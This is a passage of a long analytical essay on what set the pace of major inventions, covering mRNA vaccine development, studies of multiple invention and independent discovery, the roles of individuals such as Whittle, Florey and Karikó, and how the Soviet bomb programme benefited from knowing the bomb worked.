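Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed lipids whose charge depends on acidity. In acid they are positively charged, so they trap mRNA when a manufacturer mixes the two. At the pH of blood they are almost neutral, which makes them less toxic. After a cell takes the resulting lipid nanoparticle into an acidic compartment, the lipids become positive again and help the mRNA escape. The nanoparticles also contain cholesterol and two other lipids.

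In August 2018 the FDA approved patisiran, Alnylam's drug for a rare nerve disease. It uses lipid nanoparticles to carry short pieces of RNA that switch off a gene. Its approval showed that a company could make such particles to a regulator's standards and give them to patients repeatedly. It left open whether the particles would work for a vaccine, since patisiran's RNA is much shorter than mRNA and goes to the liver.

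Three firms led the work on mRNA: CureVac, founded in Germany in 2000, BioNTech, founded there in 2008, and Moderna, founded in 2010. Their early results were mixed:

- CureVac's prostate cancer vaccine failed to prolong patients' lives in a trial that ended in 2017.
- CureVac's rabies vaccine, the first mRNA vaccine against an infection to reach human trials, worked with needle-free injectors but hardly at all with ordinary needles.
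- Moderna's first Zika vaccine produced weak antibody responses, and the company replaced it.
- Moderna's vaccines against two bird flu strains produced good antibody responses, but there was no outbreak in which to test whether they prevented disease.

The design of the spike came from work on MERS, another coronavirus. The spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and antibodies against the later shape are much less useful. Barney Graham's group at the NIH and its collaborators found that replacing two of the MERS spike's amino acids with proline, a stiff amino acid, held it in its original shape. *Kizzmekia Corbett* (Columbia University, 2020) describes how the NIH group used MERS to rehearse a "plug and play" response to new viruses. Moderna joined the MERS project about three years before the pandemic.

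### From sequence to authorization

Chinese scientists released the sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 or 11 January 2020, depending on the time zone. Moderna had a design within two days, according to Maclean's, and finalized it with the NIH on 13 January. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, credit the MERS work, which had established how to stabilize the spike protein.

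Moderna finished its first batch for human trials on 7 February. The first volunteer received a dose in Seattle on 16 March, 66 days after the sequence came out. The phase 1 trial tested three dose sizes in 45 healthy adults to check safety and antibody levels. A phase 2 trial with 600 volunteers began in late May. Phase 3, which tested whether the vaccine prevented illness, began on 27 July.

BioNTech and the American drug company Pfizer together tested four candidates in people and chose one in time to start their main trial on the same day as Moderna. The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December.

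CureVac also made a Covid-19 vaccine, but with unmodified mRNA. Its results came in 2021.

| | Pfizer-BioNTech | Moderna | CureVac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the main trial | 43,548 | 30,420 | About 40,000 |
| mRNA per dose, micrograms | 30 | 100 | 12 |
| Modified uridine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covid-19 cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 | 83 |
| Covid-19 cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 | 145 |
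| Efficacy | 95% | 94% | 48% |

Efficacy is the proportion of cases the vaccine prevented. Pfizer's trial recorded 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost equal in size, so efficacy was about 1 − 8 ÷ 162, or 95 per cent. In Moderna's trial, all 30 severe cases were in the placebo group (University of Washington, 2021).

CureVac's result suggests how much the modified nucleosides mattered. Its volunteers had lower antibody levels, probably because the side effects of unmodified mRNA kept the dose low. But the comparison is imperfect because CureVac ran its trial later, when variants that partly escaped antibodies were common.

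### Paying before the results were in

Vaccine developers normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, so that they don't waste money on a vaccine that fails. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna began phase 2 before it published any results from phase 1, and phase 3 before phase 2 was over. Animal tests ran alongside the human ones. The vaccine was already in phase 2 when the NIH and Moderna first reported, in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, that it protected mice. Manufacturers also built up production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

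The US government covered much of the financial risk through Operation Warp Speed, which it launched in May 2020. *Super-rapid race for saving lives by developing COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) paid for the phase 2 and 3 trials of Moderna's vaccine. BARDA committed up to $955 million to its development, and in August the government ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion.

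Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development, so it risked its own on trials and factories. In July the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

Operation Warp Speed supported six vaccines of three types, much as Groves had paid for rival ways of making bomb material. No regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine, and supporting other types protected the programme in case mRNA failed.

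### What money could not speed up

A phase 3 trial depends on volunteers catching the disease in their ordinary lives. In Moderna's placebo group, people fell ill at a rate of 56.5 per 1,000 a year, so the 15,210 people in that group produced

15,210 × 0.0565 ÷ 12 ≈ 72 cases a month

At that average rate, 185 cases take about two and a half months to accumulate. More volunteers would have shortened this part of the trial, but not the wait before it. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart and counted only illnesses that began at least two weeks after the second, so no volunteer could contribute to the main result until six weeks after the first dose.

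Production was also hard to scale up. Before 2020 hardly anyone needed the special lipids in large amounts, and few companies could make them. Mixing them with mRNA was difficult because the particles form properly only when the two liquids meet at the right speed. Pfizer ran many small mixers side by side instead of designing a large one. It had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved the target, partly because raw materials arrived more slowly than planned.

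### Could the vaccines have come months sooner?

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials. Researchers would give young, healthy volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo, then deliberately expose them to the virus. Because every volunteer is exposed, a trial needs perhaps a hundred people and takes weeks. Supporters argued that the risk to young adults was small, that volunteers could consent to it, and that each month saved would prevent many deaths. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part through a campaign group, 1Day Sooner.

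Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment if a volunteer became seriously ill, and that results from young volunteers might not apply to older people. Regulators would still need safety data from thousands of people. Researchers would first have to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find an infectious dose that was not too dangerous.

The British government announced funding for a challenge study in October 2020, and researchers exposed the first of 36 young adults to the virus in March 2021. About half caught it and none became seriously ill, which supports the case that such trials could be fairly safe. But the preparation took about five months. At that pace, a government that started in April 2020 could have exposed vaccinated volunteers in September and had an answer in October. Pfizer announced its first efficacy result on 9 November, so the gain might have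 been about a month. Starting in January or preparing faster could have saved more time.

Some critics wanted the FDA to authorize the vaccines earlier, on the evidence it already had. In October 2020 the agency asked for safety data from half the volunteers covering at least two months after their second dose. Pfizer had planned to analyze its results after 32 Covid cases but dropped that analysis after talks with the FDA. It had 94 cases when it announced its results. An earlier look and a shorter safety period might have brought authorization forward by several weeks.

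China and Russia began using their own vaccines in the summer of 2020, before phase 3 trials had finished. The argument for doing the same with mRNA vaccines is strongest in hindsight, because the first two to reach Americans worked so well. But CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which had also produced antibodies in early trials, prevented only about half of cases.

The safety argument is less clear. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that when regulators first authorized Pfizer's vaccine, there were no data beyond two months after vaccination. Doctors did not identify a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, until 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated. A few more weeks of trial data would probably not have revealed it.

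Authorising the vaccines earlier would have saved lives only as fast as people could get doses. By the end of 2020, about 12 million doses had reached American states, but only about 3 million people had received one. The weeks gained would have helped more if factories and vaccination centres had also been ready sooner.

### Money withdrawn, and a flu vaccine

In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, cancelled nearly $500 million of federal funding for 22 mRNA vaccine projects. He argued that the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other types of vaccine. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress.

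Kennedy was partly right about infection, since antibody levels fell within months and new variants spread among vaccinated people. But the vaccines protected against severe illness and death, and manufacturers could update them faster than other types. The cuts could also slow the response to the next pandemic. Moderna could design its vaccine in days because the government had supported years of work on MERS when there was little commercial reason for it.

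Companies have continued without that money. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine in the summer of 2026, after its advisory panel backed it unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. Pecci (2026), in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster flu*, warns that distrust of mRNA and the timing of strain selection could limit the vaccine's impact. Officials choose the strains for each winter about six months ahead because most manufacturers grow the virus in eggs. A company that can make a vaccine faster gains little from its speed unless officials let it choose strains later.

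### Thirty-one years and 343 days

Karikó (2025), in *Developing mRNA for therapy*, counts 60 years from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first approved product. The phenomenon is better dated to 1978, when mRNA delivered to mammalian cells produced protein. The device concept dates from the 1990 mouse paper, and the first working device was arguably CureVac's influenza vaccine, which protected animals in 2012. April 2021 is a reasonable date for use on a scale that mattered. By then half of American adults had received at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, usually an mRNA one, and deaths among older people had fallen steeply. It therefore took 34 years to get from the phenomenon to a working device and 43 to reach large-scale use. Measured from the concept, the intervals were 22 and 31 years.

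| Period | What set the pace | Share | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1990 to July 1993 | First tests in mice | Experiment | 40 |
| July 1993 to January 2000 | Most researchers and firms choosing DNA or other methods | Mostly idle | 78 |
| January 2000 to August 2005 | Making mRNA that does not cause inflammation | Materials | 67 |
| August 2005 to December 2015 | Finding safe lipids and combining them with modified mRNA | Materials | 124 |
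| December 2015 to January 2020 | Small human trials and work on MERS | Experiment | 49 |
| January to December 2020 | Covid-19 trials | Experiment | 11 |
| December 2020 to April 2021 | Making doses and giving them to people | Manufacturing and organization | 4 |

Materials account for 51 per cent of the time, experiment for 27, idle time for 21 and the final rollout for 1. The idle share is open to dispute. If firms left in the 1990s because nobody could make a stable formulation cheaply, those years should count as materials time, raising its share to 72 per cent. But some of the decade after 2005 was avoidable, because the people developing lipids were mostly working on other drugs and few of them knew or cared about Karikó and Weissman's result.

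Moderna's path through 2020 divides very differently:

| Period in 2020 | What set the pace | Share | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 13 January | Designing the vaccine | Theory | 3 |
| 13 January to 16 March | Making and checking the first batch, and preparing the trial | Experiment | 63 |
| 16 March to 27 July | Phase 1 and phase 2 trials, and preparing phase 3 | Experiment | 133 |
| 27 July to 30 November | Phase 3 trial | Experiment | 126 |
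| 30 November to 18 December | FDA review | Organization | 18 |

Experiment took 94 per cent of the 343 days, organization 5 per cent and theory 1 per cent. If Moderna had designed the vaccine in an hour and every later step had taken as long as it did, authorization would have come three days earlier. Manufacturing has no share because it ran alongside the trials. If the count continued to April 2021, production and distribution would take up about a quarter of the total.

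## Whether prerequisites or people set the timing

Several of the seven technologies had more than one inventor. Engineers and physicists in four countries had patented or built cavity magnetrons before the Birmingham team did, and Whittle and von Ohain both ran jet engines in 1937. This suggests that an invention arrives soon after its prerequisites exist, whoever is working at the time. But ten years passed before anyone developed penicillin, which suggests that the timing can also depend on a particular person taking up the opportunity.

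If prerequisites set the timing, an exceptional inventor can reduce the lead time only by the short interval between when an invention becomes possible and when somebody else would have made it. If people set the timing, that interval may be years long.

### The case that inventions are in the air

In 1922 two American social scientists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Sociologists call these multiples. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that inventions come when conditions are right, and that those with only one possible inventor are very rare. He also observed that scholars had been independently discovering the existence of multiples since the early nineteenth century.

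In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) applied the argument to famous inventions. Multiples are awkward for patent law, which is supposed to reward ideas that other people would not have had. Lemley cites a history that names eight developers of the steamboat, of whom Robert Fulton is the best remembered. Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Thomas Edison found a better filament, bamboo, for a light bulb that William Sawyer and Albon Man had already developed.

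Lemley gives several reasons why this happens. Many inventors can see a new demand, or a sudden fall in the price of a component, at the same time. Most inventions are also one step in a long series, and nobody takes a step until somebody has taken the one before it. Physics also limits the number of possible solutions. Where an invention did have a single inventor, he thinks the cause was often an accident or an experimental mistake, which fits Fleming's contaminated plate.

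The argument depends heavily on what counts as the same invention. Lemley says James Watt contributed a particular implementation of the steam engine, not the concept. By that standard almost everything has several inventors, since few people work on a problem that interests nobody else. But developing the particular implementation is often the slow part. Arthur Samuel patented a magnetron with cavities in 1934, but the Allies still needed the tube that Megaw's team made in 1940.

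Lists of multiples also cannot show how common they are, because the compilers looked only for multiples and had no reason to count other inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) instead took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which was compiled for a different purpose, and searched for rival inventors of each. He counted successes, near-successes and serious attempts to build the invention, as well as written descriptions of mechanisms that could plausibly have worked, such as Lilienfeld's transistor patent. He tried to exclude copies, such as the vulcanized rubber that Thomas Hancock made after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

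Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had a rival of some sort, and 72 (38 per cent) had a rival that worked or nearly did. The share differed little among electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions and did not clearly change over the period.

Potter concludes that the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious. That seems right, but many of the rival inventors he counts worked decades apart. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his. Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began work on his in 1832. Farmers would surely have got a reaper without McCormick, but we cannot tell from the count whether they would have got it in 1832 or 1850. The count also relies on quick judgements about the histories of many inventions. For example,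 Potter dates the first runs of Whittle's and von Ohain's engines to 1939 and 1938, but both had run by the end of 1937.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

Studies of ordinary research find far fewer multiples. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed several attempts to measure them.

In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians, 1.2 per cent said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5 per cent would be beaten by the time they finished. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide better data because they deposit their results confidentially in a shared database before publishing. From 1999 to 2017, more than one team independently worked out the structure of 2.9 per cent of the proteins. In evolutionary medicine,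 5.6 per cent of lasting new technical terms first appeared in two or more papers in the same year, though some of those papers probably shared an author. Clancy puts the overall rate of independent discovery at 2 to 3 per cent.

The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply, so the patent office held a proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. This must miss many duplicates, since an inventor who hears that a rival has finished may never apply. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discoveries, points out in INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. The losers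 of a race to invent something therefore leave fewer records.

Clancy then asks how long an idea would wait if its discoverer dropped it. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that somebody else publishes it. Then

chance that nobody has published it after *n* years = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a yearly chance of 3 per cent, the result after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. With 2 per cent it is 67 per cent. So more than half of all ideas would still be unpublished two decades later. The same formula gives the time until the odds are even:

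| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Still unpublished after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | About 690 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

The calculation assumes that a project takes a year, so it treats the chance that someone else publishes first during a project as the yearly chance. If projects take two years, 74 to 82 per cent of ideas would still be unpublished after 20 years. The calculation also assumes that this chance stays constant, although better instruments and related discoveries may make an idea easier to find over time.

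The most important assumption here is that every idea has the same chance, but important ideas attract more people. Proteins that several teams solved earned an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In the bottom row of the table, Clancy illustrates what this might mean for an important paper. Nobody has measured the 10 per cent figure, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption.

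Most of the gap between the two sets of results probably arises because Potter counted some of the most important inventions of 170 years, while most of Clancy's sources counted all research, most of which is minor. Clancy thinks the major advances in knowledge would happen in much the same way without any particular person, but the minor ones would not. He worries most about important ideas that don't look important beforehand, because few people are trying to find them. Potter answers that his list includes inventions of that kind and still has a high rate of multiples, but he admits this is weak evidence because he did not separate those inventions from the rest.

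Periods when politics divided scientists also help test whether prerequisites or people set the timing. During the First World War, citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides drifted towards different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America had been able to help. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But the sudden arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously transform American mathematics, which suggests that the Americans had not missed many of the most important results.

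### What von Ohain knew

The jet engine appears on most lists of multiples, yet people still argue about whether von Ohain got the idea from Whittle. Whittle's patent became public in April 1931. Cambridge University Engineering Department's chronology, written by Whittle's son, records that the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and sent them to German research establishments and aircraft manufacturers. From 1932, von Ohain studied at Göttingen, a centre of aeronautical research. Mortimer thinks Whittle's patent must have been "the gossip of the day" there and wonders whether von Ohain's professors mentioned it, but this is a guess, since nobody recorded those conversations.

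Wright State University Libraries' *A Birthday, One Hundred Years Ago* (2011), a note on von Ohain's papers, reports that he learned of Whittle's patent while applying for his own, and that the two men later met and concluded they had worked entirely independently. In his biography, von Ohain recalled that he had to narrow his claims because of Whittle's patent, and that he thought nobody was seriously pursuing the idea in it. Sears (2002), in *Hans J. P. von Ohain*, writes that neither man knew of the other when their engines ran in 1937. If Sears means that von Ohain didn't know of Whittle's patent either, this contradicts von Ohain's own account.

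Most likely, von Ohain read Whittle's patent before he built an engine, did not know that Whittle was building one, and used a quite different layout. So the engineering was independent, but it is harder to say whether the idea was, because he dated his interest to 1933, two years after the patent came out.

Whether von Ohain had seen Whittle's patent probably matters less to the timing of the jet engine than one might think from the argument over credit. Herbert Wagner started turbojet research at Junkers in 1935 or 1936, and his axial design owed nothing to von Ohain. Wagner could have seen the patent too, but so could every engine manufacturer in Britain, and for years none of them built a jet. Reading about the idea was evidently not enough. Von Ohain also had Ernst Heinkel's money, which he got within about a year of finishing his doctorate.

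### Principles that waited

Having a rival does not show that an inventor was prompt, since both may have come along decades after the prerequisites were in place. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) uses its title phrase for things that people could have invented much earlier, such as randomized clinical trials.

In 2026 Potter tried to measure these waits. He used Claude, an AI model, to estimate when people could first have built each of 166 inventions, given the science and technology each one depended on. The wait runs from the date when several teams could have succeeded to the actual invention. The aeroplane, for instance, needed an engine that was powerful for its weight. Such engines appeared around 1880, so powered flight became feasible in the late 1880s, and the Wright brothers flew about 15 years later. Potter published the prompt and the full output for every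 invention so others could check the model's reasoning.

For more than half of the inventions, the wait was ten years or less. The wait was far longer for a minority, sometimes centuries, and most of those inventions date from before 1900. Marginal Revolution lists the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as very late, and canning and the Jacquard loom as nearly as late. When an invention was held back, the cause was more often missing technology than missing science. That agrees with the histories of the transistor and the jet engine, whose inventors had a workable idea long before they had good enough materials and components.

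Marginal Revolution calls it reassuring that people invent most useful things fairly soon after they become possible, but "fairly soon" can still be a long time. A ten-year wait counts as prompt by this standard, yet the decade in which penicillin sat idle was 65 per cent of the time between Fleming's discovery and the Normandy landings. The 15 years before the Wright brothers count as a near miss, yet the whole development of the atomic bomb took less than half that time.

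The exercise is weak evidence for any single invention. The model learned its history from writers who knew when each invention appeared and who tend to emphasize whichever component came last. This could make the prerequisites seem more recent than they were and the waits seem shorter. Requiring that several teams could have succeeded, not just one lucky one, shortens the waits further. Some waits could also be overstated, since an invention that looks overdue sometimes turns out to have needed a part nobody had thought of. No one can check the answers against a known truth. The list also contains only things that somebody eventually invented, so it leaves out any principle that people are still neglecting.

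Some ideas are neglected because nobody knows both of the findings they combine. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another group showed that fish oil makes blood thinner. He suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, a connection that specialists who knew only one of the subjects could not have made. Later experiments supported his suggestion.

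Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, looked for the same pattern on a large scale. They defined a discovery as the first report connecting a material with a property, such as a drug with a disease it treats. They used about 1.5 million papers on inorganic materials and a much larger medical database. For each pair, they took the researchers who had recently written about the material or the property and calculated the share who had written about both. If 100 researchers have written about a drug and 100 about a disease, including 20 who have written about both, the overlap is 20 out of 180 researchers, or 11 per cent. Pairs with a larger overlap tended to become discoveries sooner. This held for three properties of energy materials, for Covid-19 treatments and for most of 100 other diseases.

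They also programmed a model to pick out plausible pairs that few researchers were in a position to connect. Scientists usually took longer to discover these pairs, and sometimes did not discover them in the years studied. Yet the neglected pairs often scored at least as high as published discoveries on separate estimates based on physics or protein interactions.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) report in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that discovery is over 50 per cent slower on average, and more than a decade slower in some cases, when several human links separate the researchers who know the relevant concepts.

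This is not a reliable estimate of the time that introducing researchers to each other could save, because the study is correlational. Researchers may enter both fields because they already suspect a connection, in which case the overlap is partly a sign that a discovery is coming. The study's definition of discovery is also loose. An energy material counted as soon as a paper mentioned it together with the relevant property, and a Covid-19 drug counted once it entered a trial, whatever the result. Still, the laser was delayed while physicists and electrical engineers each knew half of what was needed to build it, and for years after 2005 few developers of lipid particles knew about Karikó and Weissman's modified RNA.

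### What seven people changed

To judge how much one person affected the timing, we need to estimate what would probably have happened without them. The delays below are rough judgements. For the bomb, they refer to the date of Hiroshima unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Person removed | Closest substitute | Likely delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | Other physicists, then the MAUD committee | None to several months | Moderate |
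| Mark Oliphant | Vannevar Bush, who already had the draft report | Weeks to about three months | Moderate |
| Leslie Groves | Another Army engineer | Several months | Moderate |
| John von Neumann | Colleagues at Los Alamos | None; perhaps months for the plutonium bomb | Weak |
| Frank Whittle | Government researchers in Britain, Junkers in Germany | Years in Britain, little in Germany | Fairly strong |
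| Howard Florey | Nobody in 1939 | Several years | Fairly strong |
| Katalin Karikó | Unmodified mRNA, or other types of vaccine | Years for a good mRNA vaccine, weeks for some Covid-19 vaccine | Moderate |

Szilard thought of the chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission, but according to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had the same idea within about a week of the news. Szilard then tried to persuade the others to keep quiet, but Joliot-Curie's team published a paper on 22 April 1939 showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later.

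Szilard's work with Fermi on reactors may have saved more time than his letter to Roosevelt did, since Soviet physicists missed the lattice design he found in 1939. The letter led to the first American committee, but that committee achieved little before the MAUD report arrived. Scientists in other countries also won official support without Szilard. Germany had a programme in 1939, and so did the Soviet Union, until the German invasion made it a lower priority. Britain followed in 1940 and Japan in 1941.

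Oliphant told the Americans that a bomb would need fast neutrons, a design that, according to Ord, their programme had spent two years without considering. A bomb using slow neutrons would fizzle, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted. The British had explained this in a report that was sitting with Briggs. However, Bush also had a draft and was having American scientists check it, so without Oliphant's visit the decision would probably have come soon after Pearl Harbor at the latest, instead of in October 1941. Even a three-month delay could have mattered, because it would have moved the bombing of Hiroshima to November 1945, and Japan might have surrendered by then.

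The main evidence that Groves made a difference is the contrast with the officer before him, who had put off buying the Tennessee site. But Groves also arrived with more authority and a clearer mandate, so his character doesn't explain all of the change. The Army had other capable engineers, including his deputy, Kenneth Nichols. If one of them had taken 10 per cent longer over the 35 months of building and running the plants, the bomb would have come three and a half months later. A cautious manager might well have lost at least that much, for instance by waiting for Fermi's reactor to run before hiring DuPont.

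Von Neumann, a mathematician, visited Los Alamos in the autumn of 1943 and argued that a more powerful implosion would compress the core so strongly that a bomb would need less plutonium. He then helped design the explosive charges. Seth Neddermeyer had already proposed implosion that spring, and James Tuck, a British physicist, suggested shaped charges to focus the blast. No good comparison shows how long the others would have taken without him, because Soviet designers had the American plans from spies. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not use implosion, so von Neumann's absence would not have changed the date of that attack, but it might have left the United States with only one bomb in August 1945.

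Whittle is easier to judge because Germany developed jets separately. In Britain, the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment had dropped gas turbine research in 1930. According to Cambridge University Engineering Department, the Establishment resumed this research in 1936 because of Whittle's company, but worked on engines to drive propellers until 1939. Even if Giffard is right that these government researchers deserve more credit than Whittle for later jets, they would have started later without him.

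Whittle might have done nothing more without Dudley Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, two former officers who approached him in 1935. Even then, the Air Ministry allowed him to work for the company for only six hours a week, while off duty, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2002). Although Williams and Tinling did not design the engine, they ended the idle years, which an official could have prevented by saying yes to Whittle in 1930.

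Florey perhaps has the best claim to have changed when a technology arrived, because for ten years anyone could have taken up the work of turning penicillin into a drug, and nobody finished it. The work also depended on Chain and Heatley. Others were starting to look for drugs made by microbes too. René Dubos in New York isolated one from a soil bacterium in 1939, though it was too toxic to inject, and Selman Waksman's laboratory found streptomycin in 1943. Somebody would probably have returned to penicillin during the 1940s, but a delay of even a year would have left the armies in Normandy with very little of it.

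Karikó's work resembles the ideas Clancy worries about, whose importance people see only afterwards. Few scientists noticed the 2005 paper, so few were likely to have been racing her and Weissman to the same result. She also persisted without grants, which suggests that she would have stopped if she had followed an ordinary career. On the other hand, CureVac's mRNA vaccine, which lacked modified nucleosides, still prevented about half of cases in its trial, and a company might have improved on that with a better dose or design. Other types of vaccine were also close behind. Britain authorized the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a modified chimpanzee virus, on 30 December 2020, 19 days after the FDA authorized Pfizer's. Without Karikó, people would probably still have had a Covid-19 vaccine that winter, but there would have been fewer doses and they would have been less effective.

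## How proof that a technology works helps followers

Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain started building jet engines before anyone knew that one could power an aircraft. A country or company that starts after someone else has succeeded can save time, but how much time it saves depends on what it can learn from the pioneer and on whether the pioneer's delays came from ignorance.

### Four things a follower can gain

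A follower may get some or all of the following:

- knowledge that the goal is reachable, at a cost somebody was able to pay;
- knowledge of which route works, for example that a reactor can make material for a bomb;
- detailed designs, with dimensions, materials and manufacturing methods;
- trained people or finished parts, such as the magnetron that the Tizard Mission took to America.

Anyone can learn from a newspaper that a technology works. Ord points out that the feasibility of the atomic bomb was a single bit of information, a yes or a no. It was still one of the most important secrets of the war, because governments could not tell whether a bomb would take years or decades. He compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. A government that spent too little would lose everything it had spent and have no weapon.

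Suppose a bomb would be worth $5 billion to a government, a programme to build one costs $2 billion, and advisers give it a 20 per cent chance of working. The expected return is 0.2 × 5 − 2, a loss of $1 billion, so the government should not start. If a rival then explodes a bomb and the estimated chance rises to 90 per cent, the expected return is 0.9 × 5 − 2, a gain of $2.5 billion, so the programme is worth starting even though the engineering is no easier. The government probably also wants a bomb more once its rival has one, so it is hard to tell how much of any reaction comes from the information and how much from fear.

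### A small programme in Moscow

Soviet physicists had done some of the theory for a bomb themselves by 1941. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated the critical mass that year. Their result was 10 kilograms, the same amount of uranium-235 that Britain's MAUD committee thought a bomb would need. The German invasion that June stopped their work.

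In the autumn of 1941, at about the time Roosevelt heard of the MAUD report, a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of it. Soviet leaders did not act on it. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes a KGB officer's recollection that Beria thought the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future. Evidence that a technology works helps a follower little if the follower does not believe it, and a spy's report is easier to doubt than the destruction of a city.

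Stalin ordered a modest research project on 28 September 1942, eleven days after Groves took over the American one. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. In May 1945 he and Beria were still asking for only 400 more people for his laboratory.

### What the spies corrected

Stolen reports helped Soviet physicists most where they had made a mistake without knowing it. Until March 1943, they believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium. That month, Kurchatov learned that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium, and his physicists then found Szilard's lattice arrangement almost immediately.

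Scientists in the Soviet programme also learned about plutonium from the reports. They then looked up a 1940 article in an American journal on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The article had been available for almost three years, but nobody in the programme had seen why it mattered.

Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work, which gave him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

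Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later gave the Soviet Union detailed designs. He also explained why plutonium would go off too early in a simple bomb. Soviet physicists could not have measured this effect themselves because they had no plutonium. In October 1945 he sent a very full description of the implosion bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy it because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

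The American government itself gave away some information when it published the Smyth Report three days after Nagasaki. The report described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. The first printing included a sentence on reactor poisoning, the effect that had shut down the first Hanford reactor. Officials cut the sentence from the second printing. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the missing sentence alerted them to the problem.

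### Four years of mining and building

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb 48 months later, on 29 August 1949. The comparable American stage, from Groves's appointment to the Trinity test, had taken 34 months. The Soviets were more than a year slower, although they knew that the bomb worked and had the design within two months of the decree.

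The war had killed about 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country. In August 1945, Soviet officials also did not know where they would get uranium. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the Americans had ore that was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent. At those grades, producing a ton of uranium takes 50 to 100 tons of Soviet ore, compared with at most two tons of the American ore.

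By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, about five times the Manhattan Project's peak. Around half of them were prospecting for or mining uranium, mostly in East Germany. According to the New York Review of Books, prisoners worked the mines in Soviet Central Asia.

The plants caused delays too. Holloway says that trouble with the first plutonium reactor closed it for a year, and that the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. A Jackson Free Press review of Michael Gordin's history of the Soviet bomb says that Fuchs saved time, but that getting and refining the fuel is the hardest part of building a bomb.

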